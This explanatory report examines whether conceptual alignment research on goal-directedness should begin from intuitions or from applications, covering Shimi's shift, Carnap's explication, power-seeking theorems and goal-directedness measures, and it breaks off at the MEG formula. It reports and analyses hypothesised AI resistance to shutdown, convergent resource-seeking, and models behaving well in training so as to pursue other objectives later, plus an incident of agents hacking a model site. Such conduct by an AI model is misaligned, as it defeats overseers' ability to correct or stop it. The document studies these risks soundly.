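# Whether conceptual research in AI alignment should be driven by concrete applications

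## What conceptual research in alignment is, and what counts as an application

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Much of the work consists of training models, testing them and inspecting their internals. Another part, conceptual research, consists of working out what the field's own terms mean. Researchers worry about models that have their own goals, deceive people or optimize for the wrong thing, but "goal", "deception" and "optimization" have no settled definitions. Researchers who try to define them disagree about where to begin. Some think a concept should be defined to suit its intended uses. Others think researchers have to work out the deepest confusions formally, or from curiosity, and that uses will follow.

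Suppose someone wants to know whether a trained language model has goals. She might begin by asking how the answer will be used, because predicting what the model will do next, deciding whether to let it run unsupervised, and arguing about the long-term dangers of AI may each require a different concept of a goal. Or she might begin by asking what a goal is, in a person, an animal or a program, hoping that a good answer will serve every later use.

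Both starting points have defenders, and the question is somewhat urgent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, uses the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a counterexample to the old objection that software cannot have goals because the goal belongs to the human operator. In that incident, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking a site where developers share models, and the goal came from another AI agent rather than a human. The invitation calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether a system has either.

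Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, report that no established method yet exists for reliably attributing goals to AI agents, and one of their experiments shows why. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, walk across a grid towards a target square and compared its steps with an optimal policy. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation that scores as high as any rule could on a given objective, here reaching the target by a shortest path. On a small grid, a search algorithm can compute one. In one version, the grid also held a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps led towards the key.

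Whether it is useful to say that the model wanted the key depends on the application. Saying that it "is drawn to keys" may help someone who only needs to predict its path, although a random wrong step would often lead towards the key as well. For someone who fears that models will defend hidden aims against correction, a detour on a grid is very little evidence of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise the same difficulty in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, using a mouse that runs through a maze towards some cheese. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it and eat it later. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

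A system is goal-directed if it acts as if it were trying to bring about some outcome. Goal-directedness is the main example in much of what follows because researchers have studied it starting both from the concept and from applications.

### Conceptual research and deconfusion

Conceptual research tries to state problems, definitions and arguments clearly, rather than to build or measure a system. The name comes from *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021), in which Adam Shimi proposed dividing the field in two. He classed work on ideas such as deception, abstraction and power-seeking as conceptual, along with the search for approaches to the problems this work uncovers. He classed experiments that test these ideas as applied, along with the adaptation of existing fields such as reinforcement learning. The division is between pieces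 of research rather than people, and he held that alignment needs both kinds. "Applied" in his sense doesn't mean "having an application", since a purely conceptual argument can have a definite use.

Other writers define the term more narrowly. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, reserves "conceptual alignment research" for work that experiments or formal methods cannot evaluate. A proof that an algorithm has a certain property would then fall outside the category, since others can check the proof, but the claim that the property is the one worth caring about would fall inside it. This report uses the wider sense, but the disagreement over applications is sharpest for work in Carlsmith's category, where neither a test nor a proof can settle whether a definition is good.

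Many alignment researchers call conceptual research "deconfusion", a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit. In MIRI's November 2018 research update, Nate Soares described deconfusion as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, he could think about infinity coherently because he had learned better concepts developed by later mathematicians, including Georg Cantor.

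MIRI used "deconfusion" to describe its own programme in particular. In 2014 it published a first research agenda on what it called agent foundations, which is theory-led research on what agents, reasoning and goals are. Textbook models of decision-making place an agent outside its world, as a chess player sits outside the board. MIRI wanted a formal account of agents that are part of the world they act in, smaller than it, forced to reason about themselves, and made of parts that may work against one another. *My research agenda in agent foundations*, a later agenda by a researcher in the same tradition, starts from optimization, which it describes as steering a system's state into a smaller region of the possible states. Its questions include whether any formal definition handles the key examples, and how to measure the amount of optimization inside a system. *Deconfusion*, Demski's index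 page on the Alignment Forum, records a narrow sense of the word, as a branch of alignment research, and a broad sense, as something one can do in any domain.

In *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion*, adamShimi (2021) favored the broad sense and defined deconfusion as dissolving confusion by reducing its object to "less confused and better understood ideas, with an application in mind". On this view, the researcher wants the version of an intuition that helps with the application, not the essence of the concept.

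He also listed symptoms of confusion. People contradict themselves about a concept or slide between meanings without noticing. They have firm intuitions about a few cases and none about the rest, or they argue about the concept without finding where they disagree. Discussions of whether a model "has goals" show several of these symptoms. A student who hasn't read the textbook is in a different position, because the answers already exist and the student only needs to study them.

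Shimi sorted the products of deconfusion by their function. He called the end product a handle, meaning an explanation of the confusing concept in clearer terms. His example is Alex Turner's mathematical definition of power-seeking for Markov decision processes, which are simple formal models of step-by-step choice. For some purposes, a handle can be non-mathematical, such as a list of representative cases or a story about how alignment might fail.

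When the clearer terms are missing, researchers have to build what he called a language. One example is Cartesian Frames, a MIRI formalism for describing how a world divides into an agent and its environment. As a rule of thumb for telling the two apart, he asked whether the application can use the result as it stands, or whether someone must first use it to clarify something else. Finally, a translation connects a confused subject to one that people already understand. Shimi knew of no example from alignment, so he took one from engineering, Claude Shannon's master's thesis, which linked electronic circuits to Boolean logic.

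Most alignment work is none of these things. Shimi excluded proposed solutions to the alignment problem and most work that uses a concept after it has been clarified, such as studying power-seeking with Turner's definition.

### What counts as an application

Shimi knew that the word "application" would annoy theorists, who are tired of justifying their work with far-fetched claims about fashionable uses. He therefore defined it broadly, as any reason for doing the research, including repairing a proposed alignment method, advancing knowledge, or satisfying curiosity.

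The reply answers the objection, but if curiosity counts as an application, then every piece of conceptual research has one. Nobody would disagree with the advice to keep an application in mind, and the dispute would only be about words. Even MIRI's most abstract work would qualify. In a comment on Shimi's post about the conceptual and the applied, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled that the agent foundations problems arose when researchers tried to sketch how to align an advanced AI and ran into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals.

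It becomes a real dispute when "application" means something that a proposed definition can fail. Three such uses recur in the literature.

One application of a concept is an argument that depends on it. Many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe rely on convergent subgoals, which are intermediate aims that help with most final goals. A machine cannot cure a disease or win at Go once it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown serves either goal, and so does acquiring resources. Shimi (2021), in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, points out that without such subgoals even a very capable system would let people shut it down, which would greatly reduce the danger. The usual argument is that goal-directed systems will tend to develop convergent subgoals. Anyone who relies on that argument needs a definition of "goal-directed" for which it holds, so a definition that excludes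 systems with convergent subgoals has failed, even if it is elegant.

An application can be a system that the concept must classify. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is very strong but does not play optimally, and for most real tasks nobody could compute an optimal policy. Shimi therefore objects to the habit of using optimal policies as a stand-in for systems with goals. A definition that admitted only optimal play would exclude AlphaGo and the average chess player, who is certainly trying to win, while one that admitted every policy would be useless. Awkward cases can test a definition in the same way. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where every route is equally good, so random wandering looks the same as a search for cheese. Any definition based on behaviour has to classify that mouse somehow.

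**A tool that someone will build with the concept.** Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted a number that developers could track during training, either to make models more autonomous or to watch for danger. They defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and turned that into a ratio:

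$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{score of random action}}{\text{best score its capabilities allow} - \text{score of random action}}$$

The scores are averages over many attempts. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. Suppose that random choice gives towers of 15 cm on average, that the model's measuring skill would let it reach 17 cm if it tried its best, and that it actually reaches 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then one half. The researchers estimated the height the model could reach by testing it separately on measuring blocks. Most of the models tested, all from early 2025 or before, had a goal-directedness below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

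These uses can require different definitions. A clumsy model that does its best scores the maximum of 1 on the ratio, which is right for a tool meant to separate effort from skill. But the argument from convergent subgoals also depends on capability, since a system that tries hard and can do very little is no great threat. The ratio also can't be computed until someone specifies a task. Researchers can use it to detect that a model is putting less than full effort into its assigned task, but they can't use it alone to discover a goal that nobody assigned, which is the kind many alignment researchers fear most.

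The question is whether conceptual research goes better when the researcher first names an argument, system or tool and derives requirements from it. Research done this way is application-led. Theory-led research starts from a basic puzzle or a formal problem, without first choosing an application.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of trained networks, mostly favours application-led research. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team recommends starting projects from a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for what the researchers ultimately care about. It also accepts projects that start from curiosity, provided they have a time limit and a proxy task as a check. Bau's reply, *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), defends curiosity-driven research. Shimi first argued against deriving goal-directedness from its uses, but later favoured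 starting from applications. MIRI said in 2018 that it valued its results for the confusion they removed, not for any engineering they made possible. Altair takes the most theoretical approach of the group in *Agent foundations* (2025). He spends his days reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, and reports that he has never felt the need to run an experiment, though his beliefs about eventual uses guide his choice of mathematics. A commenter on his essay objects that without experiments nobody can know whether the mathematics describes anything real.

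## Whether to begin from intuitions about a concept or from its uses

Shimi changed his mind about goal-directedness in 2021, and the exchange around that change covers most of the case for each starting point. He had been reading four posts in which Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, questioned whether advanced AI must have goals. Shah argued, among other things, that any behaviour can be described as pursuing a goal. Economists describe a goal with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. If a utility function assigns 1 to the exact sequence of events that a machine produces and 0 to every other sequence, the machine maximizes that function perfectly, even if all it does is twitch. Shah relied on intuition to tell real goals from contrived ones. Shimi, working with Michele Campolo and Joe Collman, wanted a firmer basis for the distinction.

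### The forward and backward approaches

The approach Shimi called "forward" starts from what people already believe about goals. He and his collaborators read widely, from Daniel Dennett's philosophy of mind to the psychology of habits, and drew out five tests for any proposed definition. The definition has to rule out concocted goals like the twitching machine's. Describing a system by its goal should help to predict what it will do, and should help more as the system becomes more goal-directed. A goal-directed system should also adapt when its surroundings change, take account of the distant effects of its actions, and achieve its goal more efficiently the more goal-directed it is. They would apply these tests first, and only then check whether the arguments about AI risk hold under that definition.

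In the backward approach, a researcher takes an argument that advanced AI would be dangerous, finds the steps that rely on goal-directedness, and asks what property would make those steps valid. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, urged this on Shimi in a comment on the five tests. He wanted a definition under which the standard arguments make sense. He added that it would be good news if none existed, because the arguments would then be wrong.

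Shimi answered that nobody could hope to prove that no such property exists. Instead, if the arguments failed for a definition close to what people ordinarily mean by a goal, he would take that as strong evidence that they fail in general. Kokotajlo thought it would be better evidence to search hard for a definition that would rescue the arguments and see whether the search failed. Kokotajlo seems right, because the forward approach checks the arguments against only a few candidates that first passed other tests, and it may have thrown out the one that would have made them work.

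### What the argument for convergent subgoals uses

Before he gave up the backward approach, Shimi tried it on the original argument for convergent subgoals, in Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them, and that one of these is a drive to improve themselves. Shimi asked which feature of goal-directedness the argument for self-improvement used, and could find only that a goal-directed system does things that clearly make it better at reaching its goal. He found the same for the drive towards rationality. He concluded, as he later recalled in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, that the arguments "depend completely on the intuitions themselves". Since analysing the arguments would only lead back to the intuition,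 he thought it better to work on the intuition directly.

That conclusion is too strong, and Omohundro's own presentation is evidence against it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a short talk on the same argument, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His example is a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off because it could then no longer play chess.

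This follows only if the robot, besides trying to win, foresees that someone may turn it off and knows that future wins depend on its continuing to run. Its goal must also cover future games, since a robot whose goal is only to win the present game has no reason to avoid being turned off afterwards. AlphaGo meets none of these conditions. It searches through positions on a Go board, and neither its power supply nor its operators appear in that search. Yet most people would say that it is trying to win. The ordinary intuition about trying therefore covers a system to which the argument doesn't apply, so the argument must depend on more than that intuition.

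The other drives depend on different assumptions. Omohundro argues that a system that can model the future effects of its actions will work out exactly what its goals are, so that later versions of itself will still serve them. It will protect those goals from change if it stores them as an explicit utility function, though he admits exceptions. A robot whose goal is to maximize the counter recording its wins could stop playing and increase the counter directly. The argument therefore requires a goal about the world outside the machine. The drive to acquire resources requires a goal that more resources would help achieve and that doesn't already give weight to the people who would lose them.

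Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had already proposed a list of traits that make up agency, and it matches these ingredients fairly well. The six traits, each a matter of degree, are self-awareness, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, sensitivity to large and distant effects, internal unity, and flexibility. Self-awareness had puzzled Shimi and his collaborators, who had read no other author who required it for goal-directedness. Someone who began with the chess robot would see at once why it belongs, because a system with no notion of itself can't set out to protect itself.

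Shimi's reason does hold for the drive towards rationality, where Omohundro relies on the expected utility theorem from economics. In his summary, an agent must behave as if it were maximizing the average value of some utility function, or others can exploit it. An exploited agent loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles without ever ending up better off.

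But suppose the traveller enjoys the drive itself. A utility function that assigns high value to the round trip makes the same behaviour rational, as Shah's construction did for the twitching machine. The theorem cannot determine whether the traveller's goal is a city or a route. Omohundro needs a prior view of what sort of thing a goal is, and here he does take that view from intuition. He also relies on intuition for the phrase "attempting to accomplish some goal" in his opening definition, on which every later step depends. Working backward from the argument therefore does not eliminate the need for intuition, though it does reveal conditions that few people would have found by thinking about the word "goal".

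### The replies to Shimi, and his reversal

In his reply to Shimi, Ngo doubted that working forward from intuitions and working backward from uses were really separate approaches. He argued that a researcher who works forward has to decide which intuitions to use. Intuitions about human goals alone would miss important ideas, and using intuitions about extreme cases such as superintelligent machines is close to starting from the arguments about risk. He agreed that the backward approach fails if it is supposed to uncover one fundamental property, but he thought nobody should expect there to be one, just as there is no formal definition of a table or of democracy. He treated agency as a loose cluster of traits and asked which of them were useful to include and how they interact.

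He described his own method in four steps:

1. It is possible to build AI systems that are dangerous in a way that intuitively involves something like agency.
2. Such systems share certain kinds of thinking, including long-term planning and the pursuit of convergent subgoals.
3. By studying that thinking, researchers can pick out traits that add a lot to the danger and little to what the system can usefully do.
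4. They can then design training that keeps some of those traits from arising.

Only the first step uses the ordinary idea of agency, and only to identify the systems in question. The third step introduces a standard that studying the ordinary concept would not supply, since the everyday meaning of "agent" doesn't determine which traits are both dangerous and dispensable. Shimi conceded that his distinction between forward and backward had been feeling shaky. He still expected to find a basic concept of goal-directedness, close to the human case, which researchers could then adapt to alignment. He modeled this approach on that of Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who starts from a core idea of causation and adjusts it to each problem.

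Kokotajlo had a narrower worry, that requiring a definition to fit intuitions before anyone tries it on the arguments may eliminate a definition that would have worked well for those arguments. He thought that intuitions should guide the search for candidate definitions but not rule any out. Shah had raised a specific case in comments on a draft of the five tests. He accepted that the test about explaining and predicting behaviour was a reasonable account of what people mean by goals, but doubted that it could reveal much about AI risk, which was his reason for wanting a definition. A machine could resist shutdown even if its behaviour were very hard to predict by attributing a goal to it. Shimi replied to Kokotajlo that he had no objection to a definition that dropped some intuitions but worked for the arguments, so little of the original disagreement remained.

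John Wentworth, an alignment researcher then trying to define abstraction, objected to a different step. Shimi had argued that goal-directedness should depend only on behaviour, because the properties he wanted to predict from it, such as safety, depend only on behaviour. Wentworth pointed out that goals cause behaviour, so a concept of goals may well need to refer to what goes on inside the system. He also questioned the choice of application, because for him the main reason to understand goals was that people have them. Alignment aims at AI that does what humans want, and stating that aim requires some account of what wanting is.

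His advice depended on how general a theory Shimi wanted. A researcher who needs a concept for one or two problems can fit the concept to those problems, and should perhaps give it another name if it leaves out much of what people call goal-directedness. A researcher who wants a general theory should collect many uses and examples and look for what unifies them. Both approaches start from uses, but the second starts from more of them.

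Later that year, Shimi wrote in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* that he had been wrong, and thanked Wentworth for pressing the point. By then he was also arguing that all deconfusion should start from applications, which contradicted what he had written earlier about goal-directedness. He said that refusing to look at applications had slowed him down because he had followed digressions without any way to check their relevance and had missed lines of research that even a quick look at the applications would have suggested. The rest of the post derives constraints from each of four applications.

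Shimi's testimony carries some weight because he was arguing against his own published view. But it is one researcher's account of his own work, and the post ends with a research programme rather than a definition. His account shows that applications gave him more to do and a way to tell what was relevant, but not whether they led him to a better concept. He also did not say exactly where his earlier argument had gone wrong. He offered the new constraints as his answer, which is fair, since he could not have derived them if the arguments had contained only the bare intuition.

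### Explication and conceptual engineering

Philosophers argued over much the same choice in the mid-twentieth century. Rudolf Carnap proposed that philosophers should often replace an unclear concept with a more exact one that serves a particular purpose, and he called this "explication". His standard example is replacing "warmer" with "temperature" (Pinder 2018, *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, sets it out in detail). In the everyday sense, whether one thing is warmer than another depends on how they feel, whereas temperature is a number that a thermometer can measure.

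Carnap set four requirements for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, and more precise. It should be fruitful, which for him meant that it helps people state general laws, as temperature does in the law relating the pressure and volume of a gas. It should be as simple as the other requirements allow. The new concept could differ from the old one when the change brought some benefit. For example, biologists stopped classing whales as fish, although the everyday word had covered them, because the narrower concept was more useful for biology.

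Pinder takes a distinction from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, on which how much similarity to give up depends on the aim. Someone building a science wants the most fruitful concept available and keeps only as much similarity as that permits. Someone who wants to clarify an existing concept stays as close to it as possible and accepts whatever fruitfulness is left. Shimi's five tests put similarity first, while Kokotajlo put fruitfulness first. Since both wanted to know whether the arguments about AI risk were sound, Kokotajlo's order suited their purpose better.

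Carnap did leave a role for intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, describes a preliminary stage in which examples and informal explanations pick out the use of the old concept that needs sharpening. Alfred Tarski's definition of truth, for example, covers "true" as in "true sentence" but not as in "true friend". After this stage, several replacements for the same concept may coexist for different purposes, and none of them is the correct one. This is close to Ngo's position and counts against Shimi's hope for a single core. Biology gives some further reason for doubt, since Okasha, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals, and the debate over apparent purpose in nature is separate from the debate over whether animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour.

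More recent philosophers call this kind of work conceptual engineering. Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, describe it as proposing which concept people should have, even if it differs from the one they do have. Carnap mostly had the sciences in mind. Sally Haslanger extended the approach to social justice by asking which concepts of gender and race would best help fight injustice, and Thomasson (2021) lists medicine, law and government among the other fields that could use it. David Chalmers, in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, compares the work to building a bridge, which engineers design, put up and then inspect. Kokotajlo was in effect asking for concepts to be judged by how well they work in use.

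### Strawson's objection

In 1963, P. F. Strawson objected that explication does not solve philosophical problems. He wrote that offering a scientific replacement for an everyday concept only serves "to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart.

Pinder argues that the objection goes beyond these famous lines. People use everyday concepts for many purposes, in courtrooms and kitchens as well as laboratories, and the philosophical puzzles arise from those uses. For example, one person finds a bowl of water warm and another finds it cold, and they wonder whether the water is really either. A thermometer reading wouldn't settle the question. In Strawson's view, a solution must show where the puzzling reasoning goes wrong and explain why it seemed right.

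Carnap replied that many such puzzles arise only because ordinary language is ambiguous, and that they disappear once people introduce more exact terms. His own work on confirmation, the relation between evidence and the theories it supports, is a good example. Carl Hempel had shown that a few plausible assumptions about confirmation lead to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other.

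In a simple version of the puzzle, E is the statement that a coin has landed heads, and H is the statement that a certain horse, which has a 1 in 100 chance, will win tomorrow. Learning E raises the probability of "E and H" from 0.005 to 0.01, so E confirms "E and H". Evidence that confirms a statement presumably also confirms whatever follows from it. H follows from "E and H", so the coin landing heads confirms that the horse will win.

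The mistake is easy to find with two definitions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Carnap. In them, P(H | E) means the probability of H given E, and t is a fixed threshold, such as 0.9:

$$\text{E makes H more probable:}\quad P(H \mid E) > P(H)$$

$$\text{E makes H probable:}\quad P(H \mid E) > t$$

The coin makes "E and H" more probable, but not probable. The step from "E and H" to H is safe only under the threshold definition, because H is always at least as probable as "E and H". Neither definition makes both steps sound, and the horse's chances remain 1 in 100. Explication meets Strawson's full demand here, though it does nothing comparable for the bowl of water. It locates the error and explains its appeal, which came from using one word for two relations.

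Others reply that a new definition need not change the subject. Sarah Sawyer observes, as Koch and colleagues report, that people kept talking about fish after they stopped counting whales as fish, and that they regarded the exclusion as a discovery about fish. Herman Cappelen likewise holds that a word's meaning can change within limits while its topic stays the same, but he has no account of what a topic is, so his view is little help in disputed cases. Pinder's reply is more useful for technical work. A football pundit can announce that she will use "statistician" for fans who never play but know all the numbers, and then argue that most referees are statisticians. There is no problem with this if her listeners follow the definition.

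An argument about AI risk can go wrong in the same way as the argument about the horse. Suppose someone argues that developers will build goal-directed systems, that goal-directed systems resist shutdown, and that developers will therefore build systems that resist shutdown. Working backward, she redefines "goal-directed" to make the second premise true, so that it now requires foresight, self-knowledge and a goal that reaches far into the future. The first premise then needs new support. People find it plausible because companies want software that completes tasks, but a program can complete a task without having any goal beyond it. If she keeps the old evidence for the first premise and the new definition for the second, she is using "goal-directed" in two senses, and her conclusion doesn't follow.

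Kokotajlo's standard therefore needs to require that a definition make every premise believable at once, in addition to making the step to convergent subgoals valid. Defining "goal-directed" as "resists shutdown" would make that step valid but leave the first premise with no support.

Strawson's own complaint matters less for predicting whether a future system will resist shutdown, because that is a question about what the system will do, and it stays the same however anyone defines "goal". The complaint matters more for Wentworth's application. If the aim is AI that does what people want, then wanting in the ordinary human sense is part of the question, and a concept fitted only to dangerous machines could leave out most of that ordinary sense.

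## How applications become constraints on a definition

In the post announcing his change of mind, Shimi listed four applications for a concept of goal-directedness and worked out what each would require of a definition. Some requirements specify systems that the definition must include, some specify systems that it must exclude, and one specifies only how two kinds of system should rank. Together, the requirements rule out several definitions that researchers have proposed.

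### The four applications

The first constraint comes from the argument about convergent subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* treats high goal-directedness as necessary for having such subgoals but not sufficient, because a highly goal-directed system may happen to have none. A single system that tries to avoid shutdown but scores low on a definition of goal-directedness is therefore enough to refute that definition, while a high-scoring system that lets people switch it off is not.

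Next, Shimi wanted to assume goal-directedness and some level of competence, instead of using optimal policies as a stand-in for systems with goals. If a danger appears only in optimal systems, studying it is probably a waste of time, since nobody is about to build one. If it also appears in merely competent systems, researchers who watch for optimality will notice it too late. The definition must therefore count competent but imperfect systems such as AlphaGo as goal-directed, without counting every policy.

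The third application concerns mesa-optimizers, a term introduced in *Risks from Learned Optimization* for trained models that themselves search for actions or plans that score well on an internal objective. Shimi found the term confusing. He also found it too narrow, because he expected some dangerous systems to have no explicit goal and to do no such search. He wanted a concept of goal-directedness that covers every mesa-optimizer and is sufficient for the paper's arguments, so that every goal-directed system should have the problems the paper describes.

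The last application is about approval-directed systems, which take the action their overseer would approve of most, whereas a pure maximizer takes whatever action best advances a fixed goal. Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah had both suggested that approval-directed systems are inherently less goal-directed, since their goal is more flexible and they would lack the usual convergent subgoals. Shimi turned this into a requirement that they score lower on goal-directedness than maximizers. He shared the intuition but admitted he could not argue for it convincingly, which makes this the weakest of the four. If someone writes a definition so that approval-directed systems score low, the low score is not evidence that these systems are safe.

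Treating each property as a set of systems, the first three applications come to this:

$$\left.\begin{array}{l}\text{systems with convergent subgoals}\\ \text{competent systems}\\ \text{mesa-optimizers}\end{array}\right\}\ \subseteq\ \text{goal-directed systems}\ \subseteq\ \text{systems to which the risk arguments apply}$$

AlphaGo is competent, so it belongs in the middle set. But one of the risk arguments is that a model might behave well during training in order to pursue a different objective later, and AlphaGo has no representation of its training or its trainers. A yes-or-no definition cannot satisfy both requirements. Shimi treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so AlphaGo could score high enough to count as goal-directed but still be below the level at which the risk arguments apply. That is impossible under a definition that gives AlphaGo the top score.

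### Maximizing some utility function

One candidate is that a system is goal-directed if its behaviour maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Shah's construction of 2018, which makes a twitching machine into a perfect maximizer, works for any policy whatever. Suppose a system has a rule that picks an action after each possible history of events. Give it this utility function, where h is the history so far and a is the next action:

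$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the system's rule picks } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The system earns 1 at every step, the most any rule could earn. Grace (2021) notes that others had made the underlying observation before Shah, and goes on to argue against his conclusion.

This candidate definition includes everything, so it passes every test that only requires certain systems to count, namely systems with convergent subgoals, AlphaGo, and all mesa-optimizers. It fails every other test because it excludes no policy, includes a stone even though the risk arguments plainly do not apply to one, and ranks approval-directed systems equal to maximizers.

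A natural repair is to let utility depend only on outcomes, such as where a robot ends up, and not on the actions or history that led there. This excludes the function above but still allows one that gives every outcome the same value. That function makes all behaviour optimal, so the definition needs another clause to exclude it. The repair also needs a reason to expect real systems to choose actions for their outcomes. Training may provide one, because developers reward models for results, and a policy that goes in circles gets less reward. But that reason comes from how people train models, not from the expected utility theorem. Shah thought that people would probably build goal-directed systems, and denied only that the theorem shows this.

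### Following an optimal policy

Optimal policies look more promising because theorems connect them to convergent subgoals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. A reward function gives each state of the environment a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

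They defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability, starting from that state, to achieve whatever goal it might have:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here V* is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from state s under the reward function R, with later rewards counting for less at a rate set by γ. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent does not choose its starting state, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The expectation averages over possible reward functions.

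Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off is stuck in one state and gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3, so it has more power than the switched-off agent.

The theorems then compare how many reward functions favour each course of action. A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), illustrates the counting with a simplified version of Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Any three different values, say 10, 5 and 0, are assigned to the three outcomes in every possible order.

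| Value of the ghost | Value of the cherry | Value of the apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Four of the six assignments make survival optimal because there are two ways to survive and one way to die. An agent that is switched off, like one that meets the ghost, can reach nothing else afterwards. Turner and colleagues conclude that in many such environments, policies that maximize long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

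"Most" here counts every reassignment of the rewards equally, although developers choose reward functions on purpose. The paper concedes this but adds that reward functions without the bad incentive may be hard to specify. It also does not settle whether an agent that seeks power in this sense would take power away from people. The most serious limitation is that the theorems cover only optimal policies in fully observable environments with finitely many states. The paper acknowledges that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal.

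Optimality therefore fails as a definition of goal-directedness. The theorems also show only that optimal agents usually have a convergent subgoal, whereas Shimi needed the converse, that any system with such a subgoal must count as goal-directed. A clumsy system that resists shutdown would refute the definition without contradicting the theorems. One of Shimi's plans was to look for a weaker condition on policies that the theorems really depend on, hoping it would turn out to be a component of goal-directedness.

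The sequel found a weaker condition, though not one that suits this purpose. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if changing its settings reliably redirects it. Suppose that for every setting under which Pac-Man chooses death, there are n rearrangements of that setting under which he chooses survival, and that no two of these rearrangements coincide. Then among all the rearrangements,

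$$\text{settings that favour survival}\ \geq\ n\times\text{settings that favour death}$$

In the table, n is 2. The proof doesn't require the agent to choose well. One procedure in the paper takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and picks death only if the number is 1, so it survives under five of the six settings. Another ignores its settings and picks one of the three outcomes at random. It also qualifies, because it survives two times in three. A procedure that always picks the ghost does not qualify.

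A random chooser thus "tends to seek power" in the paper's sense without having any goal. The theorems are better read as describing something weaker than a convergent subgoal. If the tendency were a convergent subgoal, random choice would count as goal-directed under Shimi's first requirement, and it would be hard to say which policies a definition was supposed to exclude. The theorems are about how many settings favour survival, and a majority can do so even if no individual system is trying to survive. Retargetability also cannot be used to classify a single trained model, because it is a property of a training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy.

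In his forum post on the sequel, also titled *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner later wrote that the 2021 paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as the trained system's target, and that the sequel does so to a lesser degree. Reward adjusts the network during training and so affects how it will behave in new situations, but nothing ensures that the resulting system will pursue reward there. Turner had also come to regard optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment, though he still found the sequel's results informative about decision-makers that care about things such as how many diamonds a decision leads to. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems of this kind do not establish what people have used them to support.

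### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines goal-directedness without assuming optimality. It starts from Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict the system's behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies how much the attribution helps.

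To use it, a researcher names a candidate goal in the form of a utility function U and asks what behaviour that goal would predict. The answer depends on how competent the system is, so the researcher considers every level of success that the environment allows. For each level, she takes the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids building in any assumption beyond the goal and the level of success. From this collection she picks the policy that best predicts what the system does, and compares its predictions with blind guessing:

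$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

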